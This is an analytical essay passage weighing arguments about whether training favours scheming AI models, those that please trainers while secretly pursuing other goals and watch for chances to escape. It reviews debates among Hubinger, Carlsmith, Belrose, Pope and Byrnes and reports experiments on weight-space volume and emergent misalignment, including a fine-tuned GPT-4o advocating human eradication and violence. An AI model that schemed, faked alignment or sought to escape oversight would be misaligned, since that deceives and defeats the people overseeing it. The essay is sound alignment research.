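Still, the simplicity argument for scheming has a similar gap. It compares final goals, the part of the model that is free to vary, and tends to leave out what a schemer needs to behave well anyway. Kirk raised this objection, noting that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training goal. Nobody has measured the length of the missing part for scheming, whereas for overfitting we can calculate that it is far longer than anything a constant output could save.

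Belrose and Pope are right that "simplicity" is ambiguous, and they share Carlsmith's complaint about trivial simplicity. But their evidence against scheming relies on two further measures.

They first point to research suggesting that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Scheming seems to involve chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a shallow network. This is a claim about depth, so it is a form of the speed objection and has the same limits. A model that writes out its reasoning can run many passes in sequence. Belrose responded in the comments that this makes no difference, because training has shaped each pass to imitate patterns in its data. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the data contain and would apply equally to a network of any depth.

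The other measure is frequency. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. But ordinary tasks also require sharp changes. For example, an assistant should do opposite things when told "delete the file" and "don't delete the file", and language models can do this. How close two situations are depends on how the network represents them by the time it decides what to do. For a model that understands its situation, "this is a test" and "this is a real chance to escape" might be far apart.

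Belrose and Pope reasonably offer several kinds of evidence, which they present as a brief preview of later work. But a function's smoothness doesn't determine how many steps it needs. A tendency towards shallow or smooth functions would count against schemers only to the extent that schemers are deeper or more jagged than other models that do equally well, and the essay doesn't compare them.

### Byrnes on the two sides of the coin

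After the release of GPT-5, a LessWrong user reviewing the essay praised its central point and asked what a correct counting argument would look like. The reviewer wrote that if simpler goals are more likely, training should favour the simplest one, and that there is no reason to imagine a random draw from a long list. Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing.

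Byrnes compares two pieces of text, "The goal is helpfulness" and "The goal is". A program that begins with the shorter text takes its goal from the random bits that come next. The shorter text saves 12 characters, including a space, or 96 bits. Only one of the 2⁹⁶ ways to fill those 12 characters is " helpfulness". Counting the bits saved therefore gives the same factor of 2⁹⁶ as counting the ways to fill the gap.

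This neatly answers an objection to Hubinger's count, that a large class of schemers need not contain any simple ones. If a program can leave its goal blank, a larger class allows a shorter program. This equivalence holds for strings of bits, but it carries over to a network only if the network has something like a blank and whatever random weights fill it work as a long-term goal. Most ways of filling 12 characters are gibberish, and a planner with a gibberish goal may not plan anything. Belrose and Pope argue in the essay itself that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for goals.

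Byrnes treated speed separately from both. He wrote that a speed prior counts against deception because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. He thought this was real evidence against scheming, though perhaps an infinitesimal amount. The reviewer then admitted to having tacitly assumed that deep networks behave more like a speed prior than like the standard simplicity prior. The reviewer and Byrnes had meant different things by "the simplest goal". The reviewer lowered the essay's planned score in the forum's annual review from +9 to +1.

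Another participant thought the argument could easily be repaired by weighting each goal by its complexity, which would still give a counting argument. The reviewer asked what the counting would then add. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess near 60% is very likely to be right. When some candidates are much more probable than others, we learn little from counting them. The other participant replied that one can multiply the number of goals by their probability, and that goals differing from human values are more likely overall under every reasonable weighting. That may be true, but someone would then have to defend the weighting, and nobody in the exchange calculated one.

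### What more training data can rule out

The reviewer also brought up the game in which an agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned none of them. This example supports the same point as the parody, but it involves something like a goal. It is good evidence against the blunt claim that training won't produce what developers want because many goals fit the data.

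However, the extra episodes worked because "go right" earned less reward in them. As Byrnes pointed out, a capable schemer gives the right answers during training whatever it ultimately wants, so every goal is compatible with the training data. In the addition example, each random training problem removes at least half of the remaining bad programs, and 992 problems remove nearly all of them. A thousand further problems would remove no schemers, because a schemer that understands its situation would solve them all. It would also do well on the test problems, so although the success of trained networks on new data of the same kind refutes the parody, we would see the same success from a schemer.

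The two arguments are therefore less alike than they look. A preference for short programs makes overfitting unlikely because programs that overfit must be long enough to fit the data by accident. A schemer fits the data on purpose, using abilities that an intended-goal model also needs, so the same reasoning gives no grounds for expecting its description to be long. Byrnes says his reply assumes a model that understands its situation and is able to scheme. He agrees that if there are other reasons not to expect such models, counting arguments provide negligible evidence. The agents in the coin game were not capable of scheming.

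None of this restores the strict argument. Schemers might fill most of the weight space that earns high reward, or hardly any of it, and a list of possible goals doesn't help us decide which. The parody and Bertrand's paradox show that we can't get from "there are more such goals" to a probability without a measure, and Hubinger has not supplied one for networks.

Belrose and Pope think that the hazy argument fails too, and offer a parallel argument that there are lots of ways to overfit, so without some further story overfitting deserves substantial weight. They reject this conclusion because there is now a great deal of evidence against overfitting. But Carlsmith's conclusion is about how seriously to take a possibility before such evidence arrives. Someone who knew nothing about deep learning would have been quite reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight, and would have changed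 their mind after seeing the results. There are no comparable results for schemers, because success on ordinary tests doesn't distinguish them from other models.

In the comments, Carlsmith defended this modest use of numbers. If an area has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and only about 100 others, it seems to him that even someone who doesn't think Bob chose at random should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food. That is reasonable for restaurants, because we know roughly how people choose them and what counts as one. But we don't know whether a thousand goals on a list correspond to a thousand times as many weight settings as a single goal elsewhere, or to fewer. The hazy argument is a reason to investigate scheming, but a weak reason to assign it any particular probability.

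Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't justify that figure, because it removes one bad argument for scheming and leaves any other reasons for or against it in place. A figure that low needs strong evidence that training avoids schemers, which would have to come from their points about depth and frequency. Turner limits his conclusion more carefully, to models that developers train to predict text and then lightly adjust using human feedback. He excludes systems that they deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Carlsmith's 25% is for training on long, varied tasks in the real world, so he and Turner could disagree much less than they seem to. If the hazy argument deserves less weight than Carlsmith gives it, his figure should fall, but he never said how much of it rests on that argument, so the size of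 the drop is unclear.

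## Experiments on volume and on general versus narrow solutions

According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the most weight settings produce. Researchers have tested it mainly on small networks that classify pictures. They have also studied a case closer to goals, in which a language model trained to give bad advice on one subject starts giving harmful answers on many others.

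### Trained networks and random ones

The most direct test would be to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then compare that network with a trained one. This soon becomes impossible as the number of training examples grows. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no example right, fitting ten examples would take about a thousand draws, and fitting a hundred would take about 10³⁰.

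In 2020, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* used a Gaussian process, a formula for how random networks behave when their layers are infinitely wide, to avoid this problem. In the main experiment, a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it a million times on 10,000 images, with new starting weights each time, and recorded how each trained copy labelled 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label them. The researchers then used the formula to draw a million labellings from random networks that fit the training images.

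Both methods produced the same 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random ones. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and each labelling's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the random ones 1.61%. The researchers also found strong correlations for pictures of clothing and reasonable ones for film reviews.

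This was impressive evidence that gradient descent follows volume, but it relied on the formula for infinitely wide layers. Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations don't directly apply to the finite networks people use. The experiment also treats two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to a set of 100 images, even if they behave differently on other inputs. A schemer and an intended-goal model that pass the same tests would therefore count as the same function, so the close match isn't evidence about which of them training would produce.

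### Thirty examples or six hundred

Later experiments dropped the infinite-width formula and seemed to contradict each other. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of performance. In many of their tests, the typical setting that fitted the training data did as well on new data as a carefully trained network, or better. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, far fewer than Yang and colleagues.

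To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of settings finite. They set out to estimate how many of the settings that get every training example right reach each level of accuracy on new images. They used a method from physics, where researchers use it to count the states of a system at each energy. A computer takes a random walk through the settings, typically proposing to flip three to nine weights at a time. It keeps estimates of how many settings share each combination of training and test accuracy, and uses them to make the walk less likely to move to common combinations.

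Suppose one combination has a thousand times as many settings as another. Once the estimates are right, the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the rare combination to the common one, which offsets the fact that such moves are proposed more often. Each visit to a combination also raises its estimate, by a factor that shrinks during the run. When the walk spends about the same time on every combination, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

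For the smallest of the three networks, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Images | Training examples | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
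| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 examples, gradient descent reliably finds settings that are far better than the typical setting that fits the examples, so something other than volume must be guiding it. With 600 examples, the gap between the settings it finds and the typical one is less than half as wide. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the volumes set by the architecture matter more as data increase, which explains the earlier conflict well.

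The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples. When the researchers trained on small batches of examples, as developers usually do, the gap grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach a perfect score. On the handwritten digits, the typical random setting made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On the clothing images, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So volume still leaves a good deal unexplained at 600 examples. Nobody can yet run this count on a network of ordinary size with ordinary weights.

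The case with few examples may be more relevant to arguments about goals, because no amount of training data can distinguish a schemer from an intended-goal model that behaves identically. The results with 30 examples suggest that when more than one solution fits the data, the solutions gradient descent finds may differ greatly from what volume predicts. They don't show which goals this difference would favor.

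### The space around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose use "volume hypothesis" in a slightly different sense. Pakman and colleagues ask how well settings that fit the training data perform on new data, while Scherlis and Belrose are interested in the sizes of separate regions with low training loss (the error score that training reduces). These sizes can differ enormously. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a region twice as wide along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. It adds that wide regions may not generalise well when data are scarce, which would fit the results with 30 examples.

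To estimate a local volume, Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained network and pick a random direction in weight space. They move the weights in that direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount on average, and record the distance. They repeat this for a hundred or more directions and combine the distances into a volume.

A few long directions can account for nearly all of the volume, and random directions tend to miss them. For example, if an ellipse extends 1,000 units from its centre along one axis and one unit along the other, half of all random directions reach its edge within 1.5 units, so a few measurements would make it seem small and round. With millions of weights the problem is far worse, because the formula raises the distance to the power of the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use information that the training software already stores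 about how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and search more often along directions where the loss is less sensitive. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so when two versions of the method disagree, they trust the larger figure.

During the training of Pythia 31M, the language model behind the figure of 1.2 billion bits, the local volume dropped quickly at first and then fell roughly exponentially. One would expect this whether or not gradient descent favors larger regions. Far fewer weight settings can predict English text than can produce gibberish, so any method that improves the predictions has to end up in a smaller region.

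A better test compares two networks that fit the same training data. Scherlis and Belrose trained a network with 3.4 million weights to classify small photographs, then trained a "poisoned" version with an extra reward for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still did well on its training data but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the other network's for much of training but fell below it after about 30,000 updates, when the loss on the separate set of images and the loss on ordinary new images also diverged strongly. They also found the difference in volume when they measured it using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

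Belrose and Pope had cited poisoned networks as evidence that bad solutions exist and that training avoids them. The new measurement adds a possible reason, that bad solutions occupy smaller regions. But local volume measures only one region, and the total volume of bad solutions also depends on how many such regions there are. If each bad region were a thousand times smaller than a good one but there were a million times as many bad regions, bad solutions would still fill a thousand times as much space. Scherlis and Belrose call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis and want more research before accepting any particular version of it.

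Follow-up work at EleutherAI, the research group where both of them worked, was less encouraging. The group measured local volumes in random networks with different depths, weight sizes and activation functions (the rules that determine each neuron's output). Earlier research had linked deeper networks and larger weights to more complex functions, so the group expected both to give smaller volumes, but they did not. It then trained the networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Two common activation functions gave similar local volumes, but more networks went on to learn the general rule with one than with the other. The group concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's whole inductive bias.

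A second follow-up came closer to measuring the volume of a schemer. Scherlis and Belrose had hoped that their method might eventually detect scheming, and in 2025 EleutherAI tried it on language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be either aligned or misaligned. The group thought that a model doing a lot of strategic reasoning might be more sensitive to small changes in its weights, which would give it a smaller local volume. But the misaligned models' behaviour changed slightly less on average, and the measurement distinguished the two kinds poorly. Adding noise to the models' activations instead of their weights did distinguish them, because the misaligned models changed more.

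This result doesn't support the idea that misaligned models occupy unusually small regions, but it doesn't show that they occupy large ones either. The researchers who built these models chose which goals to train into them, so the comparison doesn't show which goal training would have found without that choice. It also covers only local volumes, not the number of regions of each kind. EleutherAI became more pessimistic about the method and said it had no plans to pursue it further.

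### A model that learns to give bad advice

Fine-tuning gives a trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then advocated human eradication and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it also happens after fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice.

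A model trained only on bad answers to medical questions could learn at least two solutions. In the narrow solution, it gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves normally. In the general solution, it gives harmful answers on any subject. Training tends to produce the general solution. To find out why, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues forced models to learn the narrow one and compared the two.

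Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine turned out to be hard. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to medical questions about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not help much. The general misalignment persisted even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when the share of bad examples was low enough to eliminate it, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on other subjects worked. With that penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions.

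Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three sizes. Each time, they left the original model's weights unchanged and trained only a small addition to one of its 48 layers. The smallest addition was a list of numbers added to the layer's activations. At each size, the narrow and general versions had the same number of parameters and added the same number of operations, so neither count could explain a difference between them.

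They measured efficiency by how low the training loss could go for a given size of change. They scaled each learned addition up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller change. Size here means the norm, which gradient descent provably minimises in a linear model. The norm is not a description length, since a small change may take many digits to specify. It is a little closer to volume, because a distribution centred on the original weights gives more probability to small changes. But volume also depends on how much the weights can vary around a solution while still implementing it.

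The stability measure comes closer to measuring volume. The researchers replaced part of each learned addition with random noise. At one setting, for example, the mixture would contain 0.8 times the learned addition and 0.6 times the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level and for all three sizes. Scherlis and Belrose's method also moves the weights in random directions to see how soon the network changes, so this result is evidence that the general solution has more volume around it. However, it covers only the small set of added weights. The formula also suggests that the noise is scaled to the size of the addition. If so, the narrow solution received more noise because its norm is larger, which could explain some of its apparent instability.

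The general solution also had a lower training loss, which matters more than either measure because gradient descent could favor that solution even without any bias toward efficient ones. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned, as one would expect if the difference in loss was driving the change.

A model that is bad at everything does better on medical questions, possibly because the narrow solution needs a filter that recognises medical questions, and rare failures can add a lot to the loss. Suppose a general model always gives the target answer a probability of 0.5, which loses one bit per question. A narrow model gives it 0.6 when the filter works, but 0.001 on the 5% of questions where the filter fails. Its average loss is about 1.2 bits, even though it does better on most questions. But language models are usually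 very good at recognising medical questions, so it isn't obvious why this filter would fail so often. The penalty could also explain part of the gap, because the narrow model was learning to satisfy two demands at once.

The general solution had a lower loss, a smaller norm and a greater tolerance of noise than the narrow one. It may also have a shorter description, as "give bad advice" is shorter in English than "give bad advice if the question is medical", but nobody measured the length of either solution. Because any of these properties could explain why training favoured the general solution, the experiments don't prove that training prefers short descriptions. Lower loss is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't apply to schemers, because the usual argument assumes that a schemer and an intended-goal model earn the same reward.

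### How general the general solution is

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the training updates over time. If training could reach several solutions, some schedules might have produced a model that learned the advice equally well but stayed harmless elsewhere, but none clearly did. The apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers tested more questions, and general misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell.

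This supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning keeps finding much the same kind of solution. The forced narrow models show that other solutions exist, but the search didn't reach them, perhaps because changing the schedule doesn't change the loss. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers from an online chemistry forum. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Bad advice may therefore not be the whole cause, and part of the effect could come from further training wearing away the model's earlier safety training.

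Other studies suggest that the general solution is not fully general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. Models that they simply told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Converting the training data to another format, such as rewriting medical advice as computer code with the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

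On one popular account, fine-tuning attaches the model's behaviour to a concept it already has, such as "be evil". This concept reuse would explain why such a broad change is easy to learn. If so, models fine-tuned on different bad data should change in the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found that they sometimes do. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. At least in that model, fine-tuning on medical advice and on insecure code did not activate a single shared concept.

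Domingues and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and used 3,202 test items to score each on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could score very differently on the individual kinds. They ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But if "generally misaligned" covers many different outcomes, there is no single general solution whose length or volume we could compare with that of a narrow one.

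The effect is also sensitive to details that have little to do with goals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed well behaved through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. It would therefore have been wrong to explain the original result by how simple or deeply rooted the safe behaviour was, because the result was largely an effect of answer length.

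Domingues and colleagues conclude that the reason narrow training has such broad effects remains unclear, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods. The comparison of narrow and general solutions is the most careful test so far of anything like a choice between goals. It shows that one kind of solution can be easier to learn than another for measurable reasons, but it covers only one subject and small additions to a model.

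### Measurements nobody has made

Nobody appears to have measured the volume, description length or step count of a schemer and compared it with that of an intended-goal model that performs equally well. As of late 2026, the closest attempt is still EleutherAI's 2025 test of local volume. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the local learning coefficient, which describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, to much larger language models. But it studies mechanisms such as tracking open brackets, and it notes that even for these, a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism against which to check the estimate.

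Differences of the size that matters would also be hard to detect with current methods. Carlsmith's upper limit for a schemer's saving was about 50 bits, or a factor of about 10¹⁵ in volume. With Scherlis and Belrose's method, estimates of the same volume from different random directions vary by factors with thousands or millions of digits. This variation would hide the gap between schemers and other models unless the gap is far larger than Carlsmith supposes.

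Description length has a similar problem. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how to turn the compressed size of a network's file into a guarantee about its performance. With a training set of n independent examples and a file of C bits, the error rate on new data from the same source is very unlikely to exceed the training error by much more than

√(0.69 × C / 2n).

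For a file of a million bits and 100 million examples, this comes to about 6 percentage points. The compressed file is one description of the network, so the shortest description is at most that long but may be shorter. If a schemer's file took 900,000 bits and an intended-goal model's took 900,050, the schemer's shortest description could easily still be the longer of the two. Wilson also points out that the guarantee holds whatever kind of solution training actually favors, so a good guarantee is no evidence that training favors short descriptions.

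Researchers can't compare step counts using the total number of operations, because the architecture fixes that total. They would have to find the layer at which a schemer finishes deciding to cooperate, or count the words it uses to make that decision when it writes out its reasoning. They would then have to check whether an equally capable intended-goal model works without those steps.

A more direct experiment would test the preference itself, without using the measures. Researchers could train a schemer and an intended-goal model to earn the same reward, then continue training both on the same tasks to see whether either turns into the other, as the narrow models did once the penalty was removed. Since the rewards would be equal, a consistent drift in one direction would be evidence of inductive bias. The researchers would need a reliable way to tell the models apart while they behaved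 identically. They would also need to keep the rewards equal throughout, or they would again be measuring the effect of reward.

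## Each argument with one measure held fixed

Three hypothetical models earn the same reward and contain the same world model, which includes a concept of what the trainers want. The first also stores the trainers' goal written out in full, like Hubinger's internally aligned model. The second stores only a pointer to the concept. The third is a schemer, which has a pointer to some simpler long-term goal and must work out on every run that pleasing its trainers serves that goal.

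| Model | Bits beyond the shared parts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out goal | 2,000 | 10 |
| Pointer to the intended goal | 14 | 11 |
| Schemer | 7 + r | 15 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real network. The two pointer lengths come from Carlsmith's imaginary store of concepts, in which concept 12,634 takes 14 binary digits and concept 100 takes 7. The letter r stands for the number of bits needed for any extra machinery that scheming requires, such as a way to plan years ahead or to recognise a chance to escape. The pointer model takes one more step than the written-out model because it has to look up the concept, and the schemer takes four more steps than the pointer model because it has to reason about its situation.

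### Description length alone

Suppose training selects between these models only by description length, and each extra bit halves a model's probability. If r is 0, the schemer is seven bits shorter than the pointer model and therefore 128 times as likely. If r is 20, the schemer is 27 bits long, 13 more than the pointer model, so the pointer model is 8,192 times as likely. The two are equally likely when r is 7 bits, which is less than one character of Python. If each extra bit divided the probability by 1.5 instead of 2, the odds would shrink to about 17 to 1 and 195 to 1, but the same model would be more likely in each case.

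Robert Kirk objects that a schemer needs a pointer to the training goal too. If the schemer must store that pointer's 14 bits as well as its own 7, r is 14, the schemer has 21 bits in total, and the pointer model leads by 128 to 1. If the schemer's planner can instead find the training goal without extra code, r is 0 and the schemer leads by the same margin.

The written-out goal takes 1,986 more bits than the pointer, whatever r is. So description length gives a very strong reason to expect a model to reuse a concept it already has, but a fragile reason to expect a schemer.

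### The cheapest schemer and all schemers together

This comparison uses one schemer with one goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* does the same, because Hubinger thinks the simplest member of a class is a good proxy for the whole class under a simplicity prior. That is true if longer goals are not much more numerous than shorter ones. If there is one schemer goal of 20 bits, one of 21, one of 22 and so on, their probabilities add up to 2⁻¹⁹. The whole class then has the same probability as a single 19-bit goal, which is only one bit shorter than the simplest member.

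Now suppose that there are 2²⁰ schemer goals, or about a million, and that each takes 20 bits to specify. Each has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so together they have a probability of 1, which corresponds to 0 bits. Someone who looked only at the simplest schemer goal would conclude that the 14-bit pointer was 64 times as likely as a schemer, even though the schemer goals together have all the probability.

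They have also taken every 20-bit string, including the ones that begin with the pointer's 14 bits, so the pointer model could not exist in this code. If schemers use only half of the strings, their class costs 1 bit and there is room for the pointer. Any particular schemer is still 64 times less likely than the pointer model, but schemers together are 8,192 times as likely. (These figures leave out r. Extra machinery lengthens every schemer, however many there are, so with r at 20 their class would cost 21 bits and the pointer would lead by 128 to 1.)

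Carlsmith uses "selection simplicity" to describe how little work it takes to get any member of a class, and illustrates it with a box of gas. Spreading the molecules roughly evenly takes less work than getting them all into one corner, so the even spread is simpler in this sense. But a list of each molecule's position would be no shorter for the even spread.

Hubinger relied on this difference in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Let a be the length of the simplest aligned objective, l the number of bits needed for any long-term objective at all, and b the number of further bits needed to specify a particular one. Hubinger supposes that l < a < l + b. The simplest aligned objective is then shorter than the simplest schemer's, but schemers are favored as a class, because any string that starts with the right l bits produces a schemer, whatever bits follow.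 His approximation from the talk would give the wrong answer in this case.

For example, let a be 14, l be 5 and b be 15. The simplest schemer has 20 bits and loses by 64 to 1, while the class costs 5 bits and wins by 512 to 1. That result requires all 2¹⁵ ways of filling in the last 15 bits to give the planner a goal it can pursue. If only a fraction f of them do, the class costs

l + log₂(1/f)

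bits. At one in 512, the class costs 14 bits and ties with the aligned objective. If only a single filling works, the cost is back to 20 bits. Hubinger's comment doesn't estimate f, and it would be hard to do so without knowing how a network stores goals. He adds that a is probably greater than l + b anyway, but then a single schemer is already shorter and the count is no longer needed.

Anyone who adds up the schemers has to add up the models with the intended goal too. Hubinger's talk allows for several pointers to the same goal. If 64 14-bit pointers picked out the intended goal, their class as a whole would have a complexity of 8 bits instead of 14.

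Belrose objected that Hubinger's calculation isn't indifferent between possibilities, because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger replied that the extra weight follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. They are describing the same distribution and disagree about whether to call it indifferent, which doesn't affect whether the measure is held fixed. Hubinger states his measure in his comment and keeps to it, which he did not do in his talk.

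### Step count alone

If training selects only for staying within a cap of 12 steps, it can produce the written-out model or the pointer model but not the schemer. With a cap of 20 steps, all three are possible, and the cap gives no reason to expect one over another. With a cap of 10, only the written-out model is possible.

A penalty on each step ranks the written-out model first, the pointer model second and the schemer last. The size of the written-out model's advantage depends on the form of the penalty. If a model's probability is inversely proportional to its number of steps, the written-out model is 1.1 times as likely as the pointer model and 1.5 times as likely as the schemer. If each step halves the probability, it is twice as likely as the pointer model and 32 times as likely as the schemer.

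A speed penalty disfavours concept reuse as well as schemers. A writer could consistently argue that training avoids schemers because they are slow, or that it reuses concepts because pointers to them are short. But the first argument relies on speed and the second on simplicity, so someone who holds both needs a rule for combining the two measures.

A strict preference for few steps would produce a lookup table rather than any of the three models. A table that lists the right response to every training input needs only one lookup, and it earns full reward as long as the inputs don't change. Hubinger said in his talk that almost every prior people devise to avoid deception ends up favouring something like a lookup table. Trained networks usually do much more than recall their training data, which is good evidence that training doesn't select for few steps alone. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior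 is probably anti-deceptive* accepts this and says that in practice a speed prior never occurs without a simplicity prior.

### Volume alone

To rank the models by volume, we need to know how tightly each one constrains the network's weights. Suppose a constrained weight must lie in the correct half of its range, so a model that constrains k weights has a volume of 2⁻ᵏ. Let r be 0, and let each bit in the first table constrain one weight.

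All three models may run their steps on shared planning circuits, so that extra steps constrain no more weights. Alternatively, the network may pass each input through its layers only once and need a separate circuit for each step, with each circuit constraining 3,000 weights.

| Model | Weights constrained if steps share circuits | Weights constrained if every step needs its own |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out goal | 2,000 | 32,000 |
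| Pointer to the intended goal | 14 | 33,014 |
| Schemer | 7 | 45,007 |

The schemer has the largest volume and the written-out goal the smallest when circuits are shared, and the order reverses when they are separate. The bits and steps are the same either way, so they can't determine which model has the most volume. If each separate circuit constrained 1,000 weights instead of 3,000, the pointer model would have the largest volume, with 11,014 constrained weights against 12,000 for the written-out goal and 15,007 for the schemer.

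Even models that use the same number of weights can have different volumes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a loss of a²b², where a and b are weights between −1 and 1. Suppose any setting with a loss of at most 0.0001 is good enough. Either weight can then take any value if the other is close enough to zero, and about 5.6% of all settings qualify. If the loss were a² + b², both weights would have to be close to zero, and only about 0.008% would qualify. Both cases have two weights, but their volumes differ by a factor of about 700. Urdshals and colleagues make the corresponding point about description length, where the classical theory assumes that different weight settings always give different behaviour, which is false for neural networks.

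Developers usually draw starting weights from a distribution centred on zero. Scherlis and Belrose show that when this distribution is bell-shaped, a region's description length depends on its average distance from the centre as well as its size. For a single weight, an interval of width 0.1 around zero is about 90 times as likely as an equally wide interval three standard deviations away. A schemer whose circuits needed unusually large weights would have less volume for that reason alone.

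The order can also depend on the tolerance. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), which studies how gradient descent moves through weight space, restates the result that, for a small tolerance ε, the volume around a solution is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose the schemer's volume is ε³ and the pointer model's is 0.0001 × ε². At a tolerance of 0.01, the schemer has 100 times the pointer model's volume, but at 0.000001 the pointer model has 100 times the schemer's. So "the goal with the most volume" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a tolerance.

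Even a complete ranking by volume would predict the outcome of training only if training followed that ranking. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether this geometric account predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *You Are What You Eat* notes that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, although researchers have found the theory a useful guide.

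### The verdicts

In the table below, an argument survives if its conclusion follows when training selects among equally rewarded models by one measure alone. It fails if that measure supports the opposite conclusion or neither one. "Undetermined" means the answer depends on something nobody has measured in the relevant networks.

| Argument | Description length | Step count | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
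| Reuse is cheapest | Survives: a pointer is far shorter than a second copy | Fails: following a pointer takes at least as many steps | Undetermined: depends on how many weights the connection constrains |
| Schemers are simpler | Undetermined: true in the example only if r is below 7 | Fails: the schemer takes the most steps | Undetermined: a short pointer can have a small volume |
| Schemers are more numerous, so more likely | Undetermined: depends on how many strings give a workable goal, and on r | Undetermined: a tight cap excludes them all, but a loose one gives no way to weight them | Undetermined: nobody has estimated their total volume |
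| Schemers are slower, so less likely | Fails: running time adds no bits | Survives, if training penalises each step or the cap is tight | Undetermined: extra steps matter only if they constrain extra weights |
| Networks should overfit (the parody) | Fails: memorised answers take more bits than a rule | Survives, if a look-up counts as one step | Fails with enough data: typical settings that fit also generalise |

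Evidence that networks reuse their concepts would give us good reason to doubt that a network will store a second copy of its trainers' goal. It wouldn't help us choose between schemers and intended-goal models, because both use pointers to concepts the network already has.

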